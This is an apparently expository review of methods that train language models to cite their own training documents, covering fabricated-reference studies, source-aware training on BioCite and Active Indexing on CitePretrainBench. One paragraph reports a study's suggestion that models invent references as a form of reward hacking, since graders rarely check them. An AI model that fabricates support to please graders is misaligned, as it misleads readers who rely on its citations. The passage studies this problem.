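# Model-Centric Attribution in Large Language Models: Training Methods and Architectures That Tie Outputs to Sources

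## What it means to trace a model's output to a source

A large language model generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Attribution means linking a statement in that text to a source. Most published systems that give citations use a search engine to fetch documents, which the model then cites. Model-centric attribution changes the model's architecture or training so that the model produces the link to a source along with the answer.

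People want to trace a model's output to a source for different reasons. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists three functions of citation in scholarship: it lets readers check a claim, credits whoever did the work, and records where information came from. A link that lets a doctor check a dosage may be useless to a newspaper that suspects its archive shaped an answer and cares about credit and the origin of the information.

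### How training loses the source

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of a model's training. The model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that each word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. For documents $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ the algorithm looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

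$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(x^{(i)}; \theta),$$

where the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

Suppose an astronomy page contains the sentence "The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across". Training on it makes "3,475" more likely after "The Moon is". The formula doesn't reward the model for recording which page the number came from, and the page's title or address may not appear in the training text. Training on thousands of other pages then changes the same weights. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining data and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. The knowledge built up through many "micro-updates" and faded unless the fact appeared again.

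Training gives a model parametric knowledge, which it can state from its weights without consulting a document. The model retains facts without a usable record of where they came from. Silvello describes the training data as "lost to citation". Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, blame models' unreliable citations on standard pretraining, which takes no account of attribution.

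A language model learns to predict references as it does any other text. References follow a rigid template of names, title, venue and year. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model asked for a reference fills each slot with something statistically likely, such as a surname common in the field or a prestigious conference. Every part of the reference can therefore look right even if no such paper exists.

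Models tend to cite famous papers correctly, presumably because references to them recur so often in the training text. Xu and colleagues had 13 models generate computer science references and checked 331,809 of them. Well-known titles such as "U-Net" kept reappearing across runs. The share of invalid references rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Training cutoffs explain some of that rise, since a model cannot have memorised a paper that appeared after its training data ended. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found the same pattern in a different set of ten models, all of which invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work.

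A second cause may be later training, in which developers tune models towards answers that graders prefer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who does not look it up. Checking references costs money, so most training pipelines skip it. If that account is right, more knowledge alone will not stop models from inventing references, because the tuning rewards answers that appear supported.

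### Counting invented references

In an early study, *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) put 160 agriculture questions to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and asked for evidence with each answer. Of the 450 references it produced, 14% were real, and most of those were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess. The invented articles often listed real journals, with a volume and issue that matched the stated year, and real researchers, who sometimes worked in medicine. About half of the answers were still at least partly correct, so the model had some agricultural knowledge but could not reliably identify its sources.

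Other counts from the period varied considerably. Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), cites another 2023 study, by Pride and colleagues, that judged only 20% of GPT-4's citations correct. The studies used different questions and criteria, and no single rate describes a model.

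Newer models fabricate references less often, though the improvement is uneven. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the prompts, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the author list right only about half the time. Incorrect lists typically had the right first author and made-up coauthors, so the model was again slot-filling, this time around a reference it had partly memorised.

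The best recent result comes from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models cite Thai statutes from memory, and the two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, invented 0.2% of their citations. Those models are newer than the ones Topaz and colleagues tested, but a statute book also contains far fewer possible citations than the biomedical literature, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better models. The 0.2% also counts only citations to sections that don't exist. Zuccon and colleagues found that the real references in their sample often failed to support the claims ChatGPT had attached to them.

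### Supporting sources and contributing sources

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two accounts of what makes a citation correct, both of which are called "attribution". Its example is a model that is asked "What is the diameter of the moon?" and answers "3,475 kilometers".

A supporting source is one whose content backs the statement, whether or not the model used it. Worledge and colleagues call this "corroborative" attribution. Depending on how strict the standard is, the source must contain the statement's exact words, contain a valid paraphrase of it, or only logically imply it. Checking this means comparing the statement with the source, without reference to the model, so the same sources would support the same reply from a different model.

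A contributing source is one that influenced the output, whether or not it supports the statement. Worledge and colleagues call this "contributive" attribution. To test for it, one retrains the model without the document and sees what changes. One version of the test measures the change in the model's loss on the original reply, which rises as that reply becomes less probable. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the meaning of the replies instead. Suppose the original reply was "3,475 kilometers". The missing document contributed if the retrained model replies "At least 3,000 kilometers", which doesn't establish the original figure, but not if it replies "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing.

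A document can support a reply without having contributed to it through training, or the reverse. A NASA fact sheet published after training ended supports the reply but cannot have contributed to it through training. A quiz page that lists the diameters of planets but never mentions the Moon doesn't support the reply, though it might have contributed by making short answers in kilometres more likely. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for finding influential training data turn up documents irrelevant to the content of the output.

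The removal test can miss the sources of common facts. The Moon's diameter appears on so many pages that deleting any one of them would probably not change the reply, so by this test no single page contributed, even though the model plainly learned the number from them collectively. When a fact appears on only one training page, the page that supports the reply is very likely the one that contributed to it, so the distinction between support and contribution matters much less.

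### Training documents, supplied documents and reasoning steps

An output can trace back to three kinds of thing, and each presents a different engineering problem.

Training documents are the hardest sources to trace an output to, because the model cannot consult them when it answers a question and has only its parametric knowledge. Citing from memory means naming a training document as the source of an answer without retrieving anything; Khalifa and colleagues call this "intrinsic source citation". To make it possible, researchers give each training document a document identifier, a unique string such as a title or a code, that the model can cite. They usually start with an existing model and train it in two stages. The first is continual pretraining, which is further next-word training on new text. The second is instruction tuning, which uses example requests and responses, here to teach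 the model to give a citation with its answer.

Supplied documents can be inspected directly because they are in the model's input. Either the user pastes them in, or a search system fetches them when a question is asked, which is called retrieval. The model can then cite a document by its number. This makes invented sources much easier to catch, but it does not guarantee that the answer came from the documents. A model that learned the Moon's diameter in pretraining can state it from memory and cite whichever supplied page mentions the Moon. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the model used the source it cited. In principle, these tests take less computation than retraining, since an experimenter can delete a page from the input and run the question again.

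Earlier reasoning steps are the third kind of source. Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain-of-thought, before the answer. In a cited rationale, each step names the premises or earlier steps it rests on, so a reader can trace the conclusion back through the argument. A common way to teach a small model to do this is distillation, which trains the small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A link to another step is weaker evidence than a link to a document, because a step can follow logically from one that is false. The chain helps with verification only if it leads back to a premise that somebody can check.

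*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides methods by when they establish the link between an output and its source. Some put identifiable markers into the data or the model beforehand and later detect those markers in the output. Others take a finished model and infer which sources mattered, for instance from gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes. Markers give a more explicit answer, but they require control over training. The second approach works on existing models and yields probabilities.

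### Scoring a citation

Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in the literature. Two of them appear very often. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Suppose an answer makes three claims and gives four citations. The first claim gives the Moon's diameter and cites page A, which states it. The second gives the Moon's distance from the Earth and cites page B, which states it, and page C, which is about tides and gives no distance. The third gives the Moon's age and cites page D, which describes lunar rocks but gives no dates. Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 2/4, or 50%. Two of the three claims have full support, so recall is 2/3, or about 67%. Dropping page C would raise precision to about 67% without changing recall. Keeping only the citation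 to page A would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to about 33%, so researchers report both measures.

Often, another language model judges whether a citation is right by deciding whether the cited text implies the claim. If a dataset lists the correct sources in advance, a program can compare the model's citations with that list. When each question has exactly one correct document, recall measures only whether the model cited it. Experiments on citing from memory often use Hits@k instead, which measures how often the correct document identifier is among the model's top k guesses. A correct identifier in third place counts as a miss for Hits@1 and a hit for Hits@5.

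Papers on attribution use different terms. Worledge and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of claims with a valid source, and "attribution recall" for how many of the sources that could support a claim the system found, as a share of the total. These scores usually measure whether sources support the claims, so a model can reach 100% on both precision and recall with documents that had no influence on what it wrote.

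### The model-centric category

Schreieder and colleagues divide the field by where the knowledge comes from. Non-parametric methods retrieve outside documents when the model receives a question, and parametric methods rely on knowledge stored in the weights during training. Within the parametric group, "pure LLM" studies examine existing models as they are; data-centric methods curate, augment or synthesise training data; and model-centric methods modify the architecture or the training objective.

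Of the 134 papers in the survey, 126 used non-parametric attribution and 25 used parametric attribution, with some papers in both groups. Of those 25, 18 studied pure LLMs, four were data-centric and three were model-centric. One of the model-centric papers, by Huang and Chang, is a position paper that the survey also classifies as data-centric. The other two present methods. Khalifa and colleagues' source-aware training puts document identifiers into the pretraining text, and FARD, by Chu and colleagues, trains a student model on a teacher model's cited rationales.

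The number is small partly because of how the survey selected and classified papers. Its literature search dates from February 2025 and required the word "citation", "attribution" or "quote" in the title or abstract. The border with data-centric work is also blurred. Source-aware training leaves the architecture almost unchanged and still trains the model to predict the next word. Its most visible change is adding identifiers to the text, so the survey's own definition, read literally, could make it a data-centric method. The survey classifies WASA, a method by Lu and colleagues that trains a model to embed source-identifying signals in its output, as data-centric, although it too involves pretraining. The survey tested how consistently two people applied its categories to a sample of 30 papers, but the sample contained no parametric studies. Several methods change both the data and the training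 procedure, so readers can't learn much about how those methods work from their category.

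## Putting document identifiers into pretraining text

In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues were the first to show that a language model can learn to cite its own training documents from memory. Their method, source-aware training, inserts identifiers into the documents used for continual pretraining, then uses instruction tuning to teach the model to end each answer with an identifier. Small choices in the method matter a great deal, and some natural versions taught the model the facts but left it unable to name their source.

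### Galactica and generative retrieval

Two earlier kinds of model had learned to generate identifiers for other purposes. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) trained a science model on a corpus that included 48 million papers. It replaced the citations in the text with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, between two special markers. A researcher could then put the opening marker after a sentence and have the model predict which paper to cite there. The model learned this from citations that scientists had written, which link one paper to another but don't record which document the model learned a fact from.

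In generative retrieval, a model replaces the usual search index by generating the identifier of a relevant document from a search query. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, trained models to generate a Wikipedia article's identifier from either the article's text or a question it answers. On their largest test, the best model put the right article first for 40.4% of questions, compared with 24.3% for a conventional neural search system. When they reversed the first task and trained a model to generate the text from the identifier, it scored 0%.

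A generative retriever returns a document identifier, and another system answers the question. Source-aware training is more demanding because a single model must learn the facts, state the answer and then identify the document.

### One document under four placements

Take a document of three sentences about two invented people, with the identifier "cas-whi". Khalifa and colleagues compared four versions of the training text.

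| Placement | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| No identifier | Nora Whitfield was born in Tampa. Owen Castell studied Psychology. Nora Whitfield works at Google. |
| Beginning | **cas-whi** Nora Whitfield was born in Tampa. Owen Castell studied Psychology. Nora Whitfield works at Google. |
| End | Nora Whitfield was born in Tampa. Owen Castell studied Psychology. Nora Whitfield works at Google. **cas-whi** |
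| After every sentence | Nora Whitfield was born in Tampa. **cas-whi** Owen Castell studied Psychology. **cas-whi** Nora Whitfield works at Google. **cas-whi** |

Like Galactica's citations, each identifier sits between two special markers, which the table leaves out. Training maximises the same sum as ordinary pretraining, $\sum_i \log P(\hat{x}^{(i)}; \theta)$, where $\hat{x}^{(i)}$ is document $i$ with its identifier inserted, so the model learns to predict the identifier like any other text. Khalifa and colleagues' published code includes a setting that gives extra weight to errors on identifiers, with a comment that it makes little difference.

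The placement of the identifier determines what the model is trained to predict. Let $c$ be the identifier and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ the document's sentences. With the identifier at the beginning, the model is trained to predict the sentences from the identifier, $P(s_1, s_2, s_3 \mid c)$. With the identifier at the end, it is trained to predict the identifier from the whole document, $P(c \mid s_1, s_2, s_3)$. Repeating the identifier throughout the document also trains the model to predict it from the first sentence alone, $P(c \mid s_1)$, and then from progressively longer stretches of text. When a user asks where Nora Whitfield was born, the model has to predict the identifier from only the question and its own answer, which is closest to $P(c \mid s_1)$.

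### Keeping neighbouring documents apart

Training on one short document at a time would waste most of a processor's capacity, so developers pack several into a single training sequence with a separator between them. As the model processes each token (a word or a piece of a word), a mechanism called attention lets it draw on every earlier token in the sequence, even those in documents before the separator.

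That can tie an identifier to the wrong documents. If documents about a chess player and a nurse come before the Whitfield document in the same sequence, the model predicts "cas-whi" partly from those documents and learns to associate the identifier with them. In early experiments, Khalifa and colleagues found that this badly damaged the model's ability to cite.

Their remedy was to change the attention mask, which sets the earlier tokens that each token can draw on. If $d(i)$ is the document that contains token $i$, then token $i$ can draw on token $j$ only when

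$$j \le i \quad \text{and} \quad \big(\, i \text{ is not part of an identifier} \ \text{ or } \ d(j) = d(i) \,\big).$$

Ordinary words can still draw on the preceding documents. The tokens of an identifier can draw only on their own.

### From an answer to an identifier

Each instruction-tuning example consists of a prompt $z$, a correct response $r$ and the identifier $c$ of a document that supports it. The prompt asks the model to answer a question and provide evidence. Over $l$ examples, training maximises

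$$\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log \Big[ P(r^{(i)} \mid z^{(i)}; \theta) \; P(c^{(i)} \mid r^{(i)}, z^{(i)}; \theta) \Big].$$

The first factor trains the model to produce the right answer. The second trains it to produce the right identifier given the question and the answer, so the model generates its citation after its answer. This stage is meant to draw out facts and identifiers that the model already stored during continual pretraining.

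Khalifa and colleagues also tried a fifth set-up, which they call chain-of-thought attribution. The identifier goes at the end of the document, as in the third row of the table, but the model recites part of the document before giving the identifier. Asked where Nora Whitfield was born, it answers "Tampa", reproduces the sentences about Owen Castell's degree and Whitfield's job, and then gives "cas-whi". The recitation puts much of the document into the model's context, so the final prediction resembles the one it was trained to make in pretraining.

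Without constraints, a model could generate a plausible identifier that belongs to no document. Khalifa and colleagues prevented this with a technique from *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020), which used it to make a model generate valid Wikipedia titles. A program stores all the real identifiers in a prefix tree, a branching structure in which identifiers that start the same way share a branch. If "cas-whi" and "cas-mor-lee" are the only real identifiers that begin with "cas", then once the model has written "cas-", the program blocks every continuation except those that lead to "whi" or "mor". The program uses beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at once, and ranks the finished identifiers by probability to calculate Hits@k.

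The tree remains manageable for large collections. De Cao and colleagues stored about six million Wikipedia titles in roughly 600 megabytes. Their model matched names in a text to Wikipedia articles, with an average score of 85.1 when it could generate only real titles and 79.6 when it could generate anything. *GRAFT* (2026), a system for exploring scientific literature, uses the same kind of tree and keeps 50 candidates at a time.

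In source-aware training, the restriction applies only to the identifier. The model writes its answer freely, then the program adds the marker that opens an identifier and starts the restricted search. The model therefore cannot invent a source, but it can still cite the wrong real document. It also cannot decline to cite, so every answer gets a citation.

### The BioCite corpus and the held-out test

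To control which facts the model could learn, Khalifa and colleagues built BioCite, a corpus of 100,000 documents about fictional people. They started from biographies that each contain six facts: a birth date, a birth city, a field of study, a university, an employer and a work city. Each kind of fact has one sentence template, and every sentence gives the person's full name, so the model doesn't have to resolve pronouns. They made each document by randomly picking two to four biographies and drawing some facts from each. The average document has about four sentences and 57 tokens.

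Each fact appears in exactly one document, so every question has a single correct citation. But the facts about one person are usually spread across several documents. Knowing that a question is about Nora Whitfield isn't enough to identify the source, since her birthplace and her employer may come from different documents.

Each identifier consists of the first three letters of every surname in the document, joined by hyphens in random order. Many people in the corpus share a surname because the surnames come from a list of only 557.

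The experiments used TinyLlama, a very small open language model with 1.1 billion weights. It went through the corpus ten times in continual pretraining and through the tuning examples three times. All 100,000 documents were in the pretraining text, but the tuning questions covered only half of them. The main test asked 20,000 questions about the other half, which Khalifa and colleagues call "out-of-domain". The model had read those documents along with their identifiers, but had never seen a question about them followed by a citation. The test therefore measures whether the model's ability to cite generalizes to documents without tuning examples. A developer would need it to, since writing example questions for every document in a real pretraining corpus would cost far too much.

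### Two set-ups that generalised

The model could cite the held-out documents only when the identifier was repeated after every sentence or when the model recited the rest of the document before naming it.

When the identifier came once at the end, without recitation, the model learned the facts but cited them poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had tied the identifier to the whole document, while a question supplies only one fact. They point out that Tay and colleagues used the same document-to-identifier objective successfully for retrieval. That success evidently doesn't carry over to a model that has to cite its own answers.

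Putting the identifier at the beginning did even worse, because it also made the answers less accurate. The model had probably learned to recall facts after seeing the identifier, which was missing at test time. Source information at the start of a document can be useful for other purposes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn more efficiently from the same data when training documents come with their web addresses. Addresses scrambled into meaningless codes worked as well as readable ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping related documents. A model can use an address this way without being able to name it afterwards.

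With repetition, the model answered 88.8% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. Khalifa and colleagues conjecture that source-aware training grounds the model more firmly in its training text. The gap is hard to interpret because replacing the surname-based identifiers with random numbers changed answer accuracy by about as much.

The Hits@1 score for repetition was 47.3%. In these experiments Hits@1 covers only the questions that the model answered correctly, so it overstates how often a user would get both a right answer and the right source. The joint rate is

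$$0.888 \times 0.473 \approx 0.42.$$

Out of 100 questions, the model answers about 42 correctly with the correct citation, 47 correctly with the wrong citation, and 11 incorrectly. A random guess among 100,000 documents would almost never be right, so the model has clearly learned a lot about where its facts came from. Still, a reader who relied on the citations would go to the wrong document more often than the right one.

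### What the two set-ups cost

Repetition increased the number of pretraining tokens by about 80%. The increase is so large partly because BioCite's sentences are short, at about 14 tokens each, and an identifier with its markers adds about 11 more. Longer sentences would reduce the percentage, unless the identifiers were also longer.

The other cost is a decline in the model's general command of language. Khalifa and colleagues tracked this with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

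$$\exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) \right).$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Khalifa and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. It rose in every set-up, even without identifiers, because thousands of template sentences about fictional people don't resemble normal prose, so the fair comparison is with the model trained on BioCite without identifiers. Repetition gave the highest perplexity. Putting the identifier at the beginning also gave very high perplexity, even though it appeared only once per document. Recitation had higher perplexity than the model without identifiers but much lower perplexity than repetition, and the researchers consider it the best balance between citing and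 general quality.

Their summary describes attribution "without a substantial impact on the model's quality". That describes recitation more fairly than repetition, and the 47.3% comes from repetition.

Recitation moves some of the work to inference time. In BioCite, the model has to reproduce only a few short sentences before it reaches the identifier. For a real article, it might have to recite thousands of words, and each error could lead it towards a different document.

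### Shuffled sentences and longer documents

All of these results depend on data augmentation, which here means showing the model several versions of each document. Khalifa and colleagues included every document three times with its sentences in different orders, which raised the corpus from 5.7 million tokens to 17.1 million. Repetition adds more text, so the set-up that scored 47.3% trained on more than five times as much text as the original corpus.

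They compared this shuffling with another augmentation, which copies each fact into several random documents. Copying facts improved the answers but left Hits@1 unchanged. Only shuffling improved the citations. This may be partly because a copied fact no longer belongs to one document, so the repeated training examples don't tie it to a single identifier.

Shuffling may also counter a shortcut. When the identifier follows every sentence, the model can copy later occurrences from the first. It has to infer the identifier from a fact only at the first occurrence, after the document's opening sentence. Shuffling puts a different fact in that position.

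Documents with more facts were harder to cite. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of an identifier, which has to be associated with more knowledge as the document grows. The copying shortcut would produce the same pattern. With three random orders, a given fact has about an 88% chance of coming first at least once in a two-sentence document, but only a 33% chance in an eight-sentence one. But the shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because citation also declined with length under recitation, where the identifier appears only once. Tay and colleagues saw a related effect in retrieval, where performance dropped substantially when they trained on more than the first 64 tokens of each article. BioCite's documents average about 64 tokens, and most web documents are much longer.

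### Meaningful identifiers and guessing from surnames

An identifier made from surnames gives the model something familiar to attach facts to, but it also reveals part of the answer. Taylor and colleagues had earlier faced a similar choice between paper titles and alphanumeric codes when developing Galactica. They found that titles gave more accurate citations, although their smaller models were more likely to invent titles than codes. Restricting decoding to real identifiers prevents such inventions, but a model can still guess a real identifier from the wording of the question.

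Khalifa and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they compared pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. If the model relied on the surname alone, its guesses for both questions should be much the same. They took the top ten guesses for each question and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of identifiers the two lists share divided by the number of distinct identifiers across both. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The average over 352,000 pairs was 0.08.

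So the surname can't be the only cue, but it may well be one. Khalifa and colleagues show the top three guesses for two questions about people named West, and five of the six identifiers contain "wes". The two lists barely overlap, but the surname seems to have narrowed the search in both cases. It can't narrow the search very far, because with 557 surnames and an average of three people per document, a typical surname appears in around 540 documents. Choosing among those at random would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

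The second check replaced the surnames with random eight-digit numbers. Hits@1 fell from 47.3% to 39.8%. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of associating facts with digits, though losing the surname hint could explain some of it. Answer accuracy rose to 95.9%, so the joint rate was about 38%, only four points below the rate with surnames. This check gives the stronger evidence that the model had learned links between facts and documents, because nothing in a question about Nora Whitfield's employer could help it guess a random number.

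### The limits of a corpus with one source per fact

BioCite states each fact once, in a fixed template, and its test questions also come from templates. A model can do well by linking one sentence pattern to one identifier. Real documents contain paraphrases, points spread over several paragraphs and ideas left for the reader to infer. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating the identifier brought little or no improvement on real documents.

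Real facts also tend to have many sources, but each fact in BioCite has only one. BioCite therefore offers no evidence about which of several sources a model would cite, or what it would do if two conflicted. Khalifa and colleagues leave citing several documents to future work. Having one source per fact also means that the supporting source is almost certainly the contributing source, so a correct citation cannot show which of these the model has learned to report.

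The experiments also differ from practice because the people in them are invented. TinyLlama's earlier training data did not include them, so every fact about them first appeared with an identifier nearby. An existing model has already learned most common knowledge from pretraining text without identifiers. Training it further on an encyclopedia article with an identifier may teach it little new, and these experiments cannot show whether it would link the facts it had already learned to the identifier.

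BioCite is also far smaller than the training corpus of a working system. It has 5.7 million tokens before augmentation, while Galactica's corpus had 106 billion, nearly 19,000 times as many. Khalifa and colleagues chose a small model and corpus because running hundreds of experiments at full scale would have taken too much computing power. They suggest that developers could limit the extra computation by attaching identifiers only to sources they consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. The rest of the corpus would still shape the model's answers, so unless the model could also decline to cite, it would name a labelled source even for a fact it had learned from an unlabelled page.

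## Teaching the link between facts and identifiers with generated questions

Source-aware training had example questions for only some of its documents. Active Indexing, a method from Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to write questions and answers about every document. Adding these to the continual pretraining text gives the model being trained practice in connecting facts with identifiers. In tests on real articles, web pages and scientific papers, correct citations became much more common, rising from 2.4% to 32.6% on one task, but most citations were still wrong.

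### One page in three kinds of training text

Huang and colleagues chose titles as identifiers after a preliminary test. They trained a Llama model with about one billion weights on scientific papers that each ended in an identifier, then gave it the text of a paper and had it rank the identifiers. The model ranked the right identifier first 53.3% of the time when the identifiers were titles, and 2.0% of the time when they were numbers that encoded the paper's topic. Titles had an advantage from the start, since the model could match 9.7% of the papers to their titles without extra training.

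Suppose the corpus includes a web page called "White House" that gives the building's location, construction dates and architect. Huang and colleagues' baseline, Passive Indexing, adds the page's title after every 768 tokens, much like source-aware training, which can put an identifier at the end of a document.

Forward augmentation trains the model to recall facts from a page when given its title. A second language model picks out up to ten people, places, dates or other entities on the page and writes questions about each. Every question names the title, such as "According to 'White House', when did construction take place?", with the answer 1792 to 1800. The model is trained on the question and answer without the page, so it has to learn to associate the dates with that title. This trains $P(a \mid q, t)$, where $t$ is the title, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer.

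Backward augmentation trains the model to predict the title from the facts. A search program takes a passage from the White House page and finds related passages in one to three other documents, perhaps a history of the United States and an article about the dollar. A language model then writes a task that draws on all of them, such as explaining how the country developed. The answer must give a title after each claim, so a statement $s$ about the White House comes directly before "White House". The model therefore learns $P(t \mid q, s)$, which is very close to the prediction it makes when it cites a source for a user.

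When a title is appended to a page, the training text presents each fact only in that page's wording and context. Generated answers restate the fact in new words and place it beside facts from other documents. Switching sources within an answer probably also helps, since the model can't simply copy the previous identifier.

Writing all this text with a leading model would have been expensive, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write a first batch, then trained two small Qwen models to imitate it and produce the rest. In a separate test of backward augmentation on a Llama model, text from GPT-4.1-mini gave a citation precision of 30.6%, while a larger amount from the small generator gave 25.3%.

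The generated text also contains mistakes. Huang and colleagues print four sample questions about the director Jack Arnold and the television series "Alias Smith and Jones". Two of the answers include a statement that the document lacks the requested information. The answers also place the series in the 1950s, although it first aired in 1971. Training on such an answer links a false statement to a real title, and the model may later cite the article for something it doesn't contain.

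Instruction tuning on a small set of real questions follows continual pretraining. The model then answers without being given any documents, and a program restricts its citations to titles in the corpus, as in source-aware training.

### The four tasks in CitePretrainBench

To test the method, Huang and colleagues assembled a benchmark called CitePretrainBench from four existing sets of questions.

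| Task | Questions | Documents | A citation counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Factual questions with long answers that draw on several articles | Wikipedia articles | the document supports the claim |
| ELI5 | Open-ended questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum | Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | the document supports the claim |
| SciQAG | Short questions about a paper's content | 22,743 scientific papers | it names the paper behind the question |
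| RepliQA | Short questions about invented people and events | 7,182 fictional documents | it names the document behind the question |

These documents are much harder to index than BioCite's fictional biographies. The scientific papers average about 5,000 tokens, compared with 57 for a BioCite document. The benchmark also mixes old and new knowledge. A model has probably seen most of the Wikipedia articles in its original pretraining, but the RepliQA documents were written after the models' training data ended.

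Scores on different tasks aren't directly comparable. SciQAG and RepliQA require a citation to match the one expected document, which is stricter than having a model judge whether a document supports a claim. Huang and colleagues found that 7% of one model's RepliQA answers cited a document that supported the answer but was not the expected one.

### Better citations, most of them still wrong

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The table shows its citation precision in per cent after different kinds of continual pretraining, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

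| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Appended titles (Passive Indexing) | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after every fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward augmentation | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward augmentation | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both (Active Indexing) | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
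| GPT-4.1 without extra training | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

Appending titles barely helped on SciQAG and RepliQA. Repeating the title after every fact barely helped there either, although it had worked very well on BioCite. Backward augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. Adding forward augmentation helped on three tasks but made almost no difference on ASQA.

Even after Active Indexing, about two in three of the model's citations on SciQAG were wrong, and about three in four on RepliQA. Other models did somewhat better. Qwen-2.5-14B, which is twice the size, got 40.9% of its citations right on ASQA, the highest score for any model on any of the four tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.3% on SciQAG and 36.2% on RepliQA, ahead of the larger Qwen model on both, so size isn't the only factor.

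Answer quality and citation quality also did not always match. Asked why online communities crumble as they grow, one model gave a sound answer but supported it mainly with a page about the far right in Canada. When the same model was asked why so many drugs cause a dry mouth, its citations all supported its claims, but it never gave a reason.

Answers improved along with citations on most tasks. Compared with appending titles, Active Indexing raised the score for correct answers from 24.8 to 31.9 on RepliQA and from 21.5 to 27.6 on ASQA. On SciQAG the model scored 65.9 before it had indexed any of the papers and 66.6 afterwards, so Active Indexing mostly taught it which paper to cite for answers it could already give. Such a paper may well be a supporting source, but the scores are little evidence that it is a contributing one.

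GPT-4.1 answered much better than the Qwen models, scoring 93.0 on SciQAG, but it got no citations right on SciQAG or ELI5. It is a dated baseline, released by OpenAI in early 2025, and it was at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues could not restrict its output to real titles. They also had a language model write or rename titles for many of the web pages, so GPT-4.1 could not have learned those titles.

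The SciQAG papers kept their real titles, but most are presumably obscure. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) describes experiments by Niimi on GPT-4.1's memory of computer science papers. The model reproduced the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word, but mostly made up the details of papers with fewer than about 90. Newer models invent fewer references, so GPT-4.1's scores of zero don't show what the best models can do now.

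### Memorising a title and using it

To see why appended titles fail, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the RepliQA documents alone and asked it for a document's title under four conditions. The first condition supplied the whole document, and the last supplied only a question and the model's own answer, as in ordinary use. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the right title first.

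| What the model receives | Appended titles | Appended titles, more passes | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| Part of the document | 5.8 | 10.6 | 72.8 |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6 | 6.6 | 66.4 |
| The question and its own answer | 7.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 |

More training passes over the text with appended titles made the model far better at naming a document it was reading but slightly worse at citing one from memory. As on BioCite, the model had probably tied the identifier to the whole document. Active Indexing narrowed the gap but did not close it. The drop from 66.4% to 54.2% in the last two rows suggests that a wrong answer often leads the model to cite a wrong source.

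After Active Indexing, the right title was among the model's top ten guesses 88.4% of the time, even when the model worked from its own answer. It had thousands of titles to choose from, and it often ranked a wrong one first. A program could look up those ten documents and check which one supports the answer. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports large gains in accuracy from a similar check of a model's references against a database, especially as a separate step after the model has finished writing. Checking titles this way would require keeping the documents available, so the system would no longer cite purely from memory.

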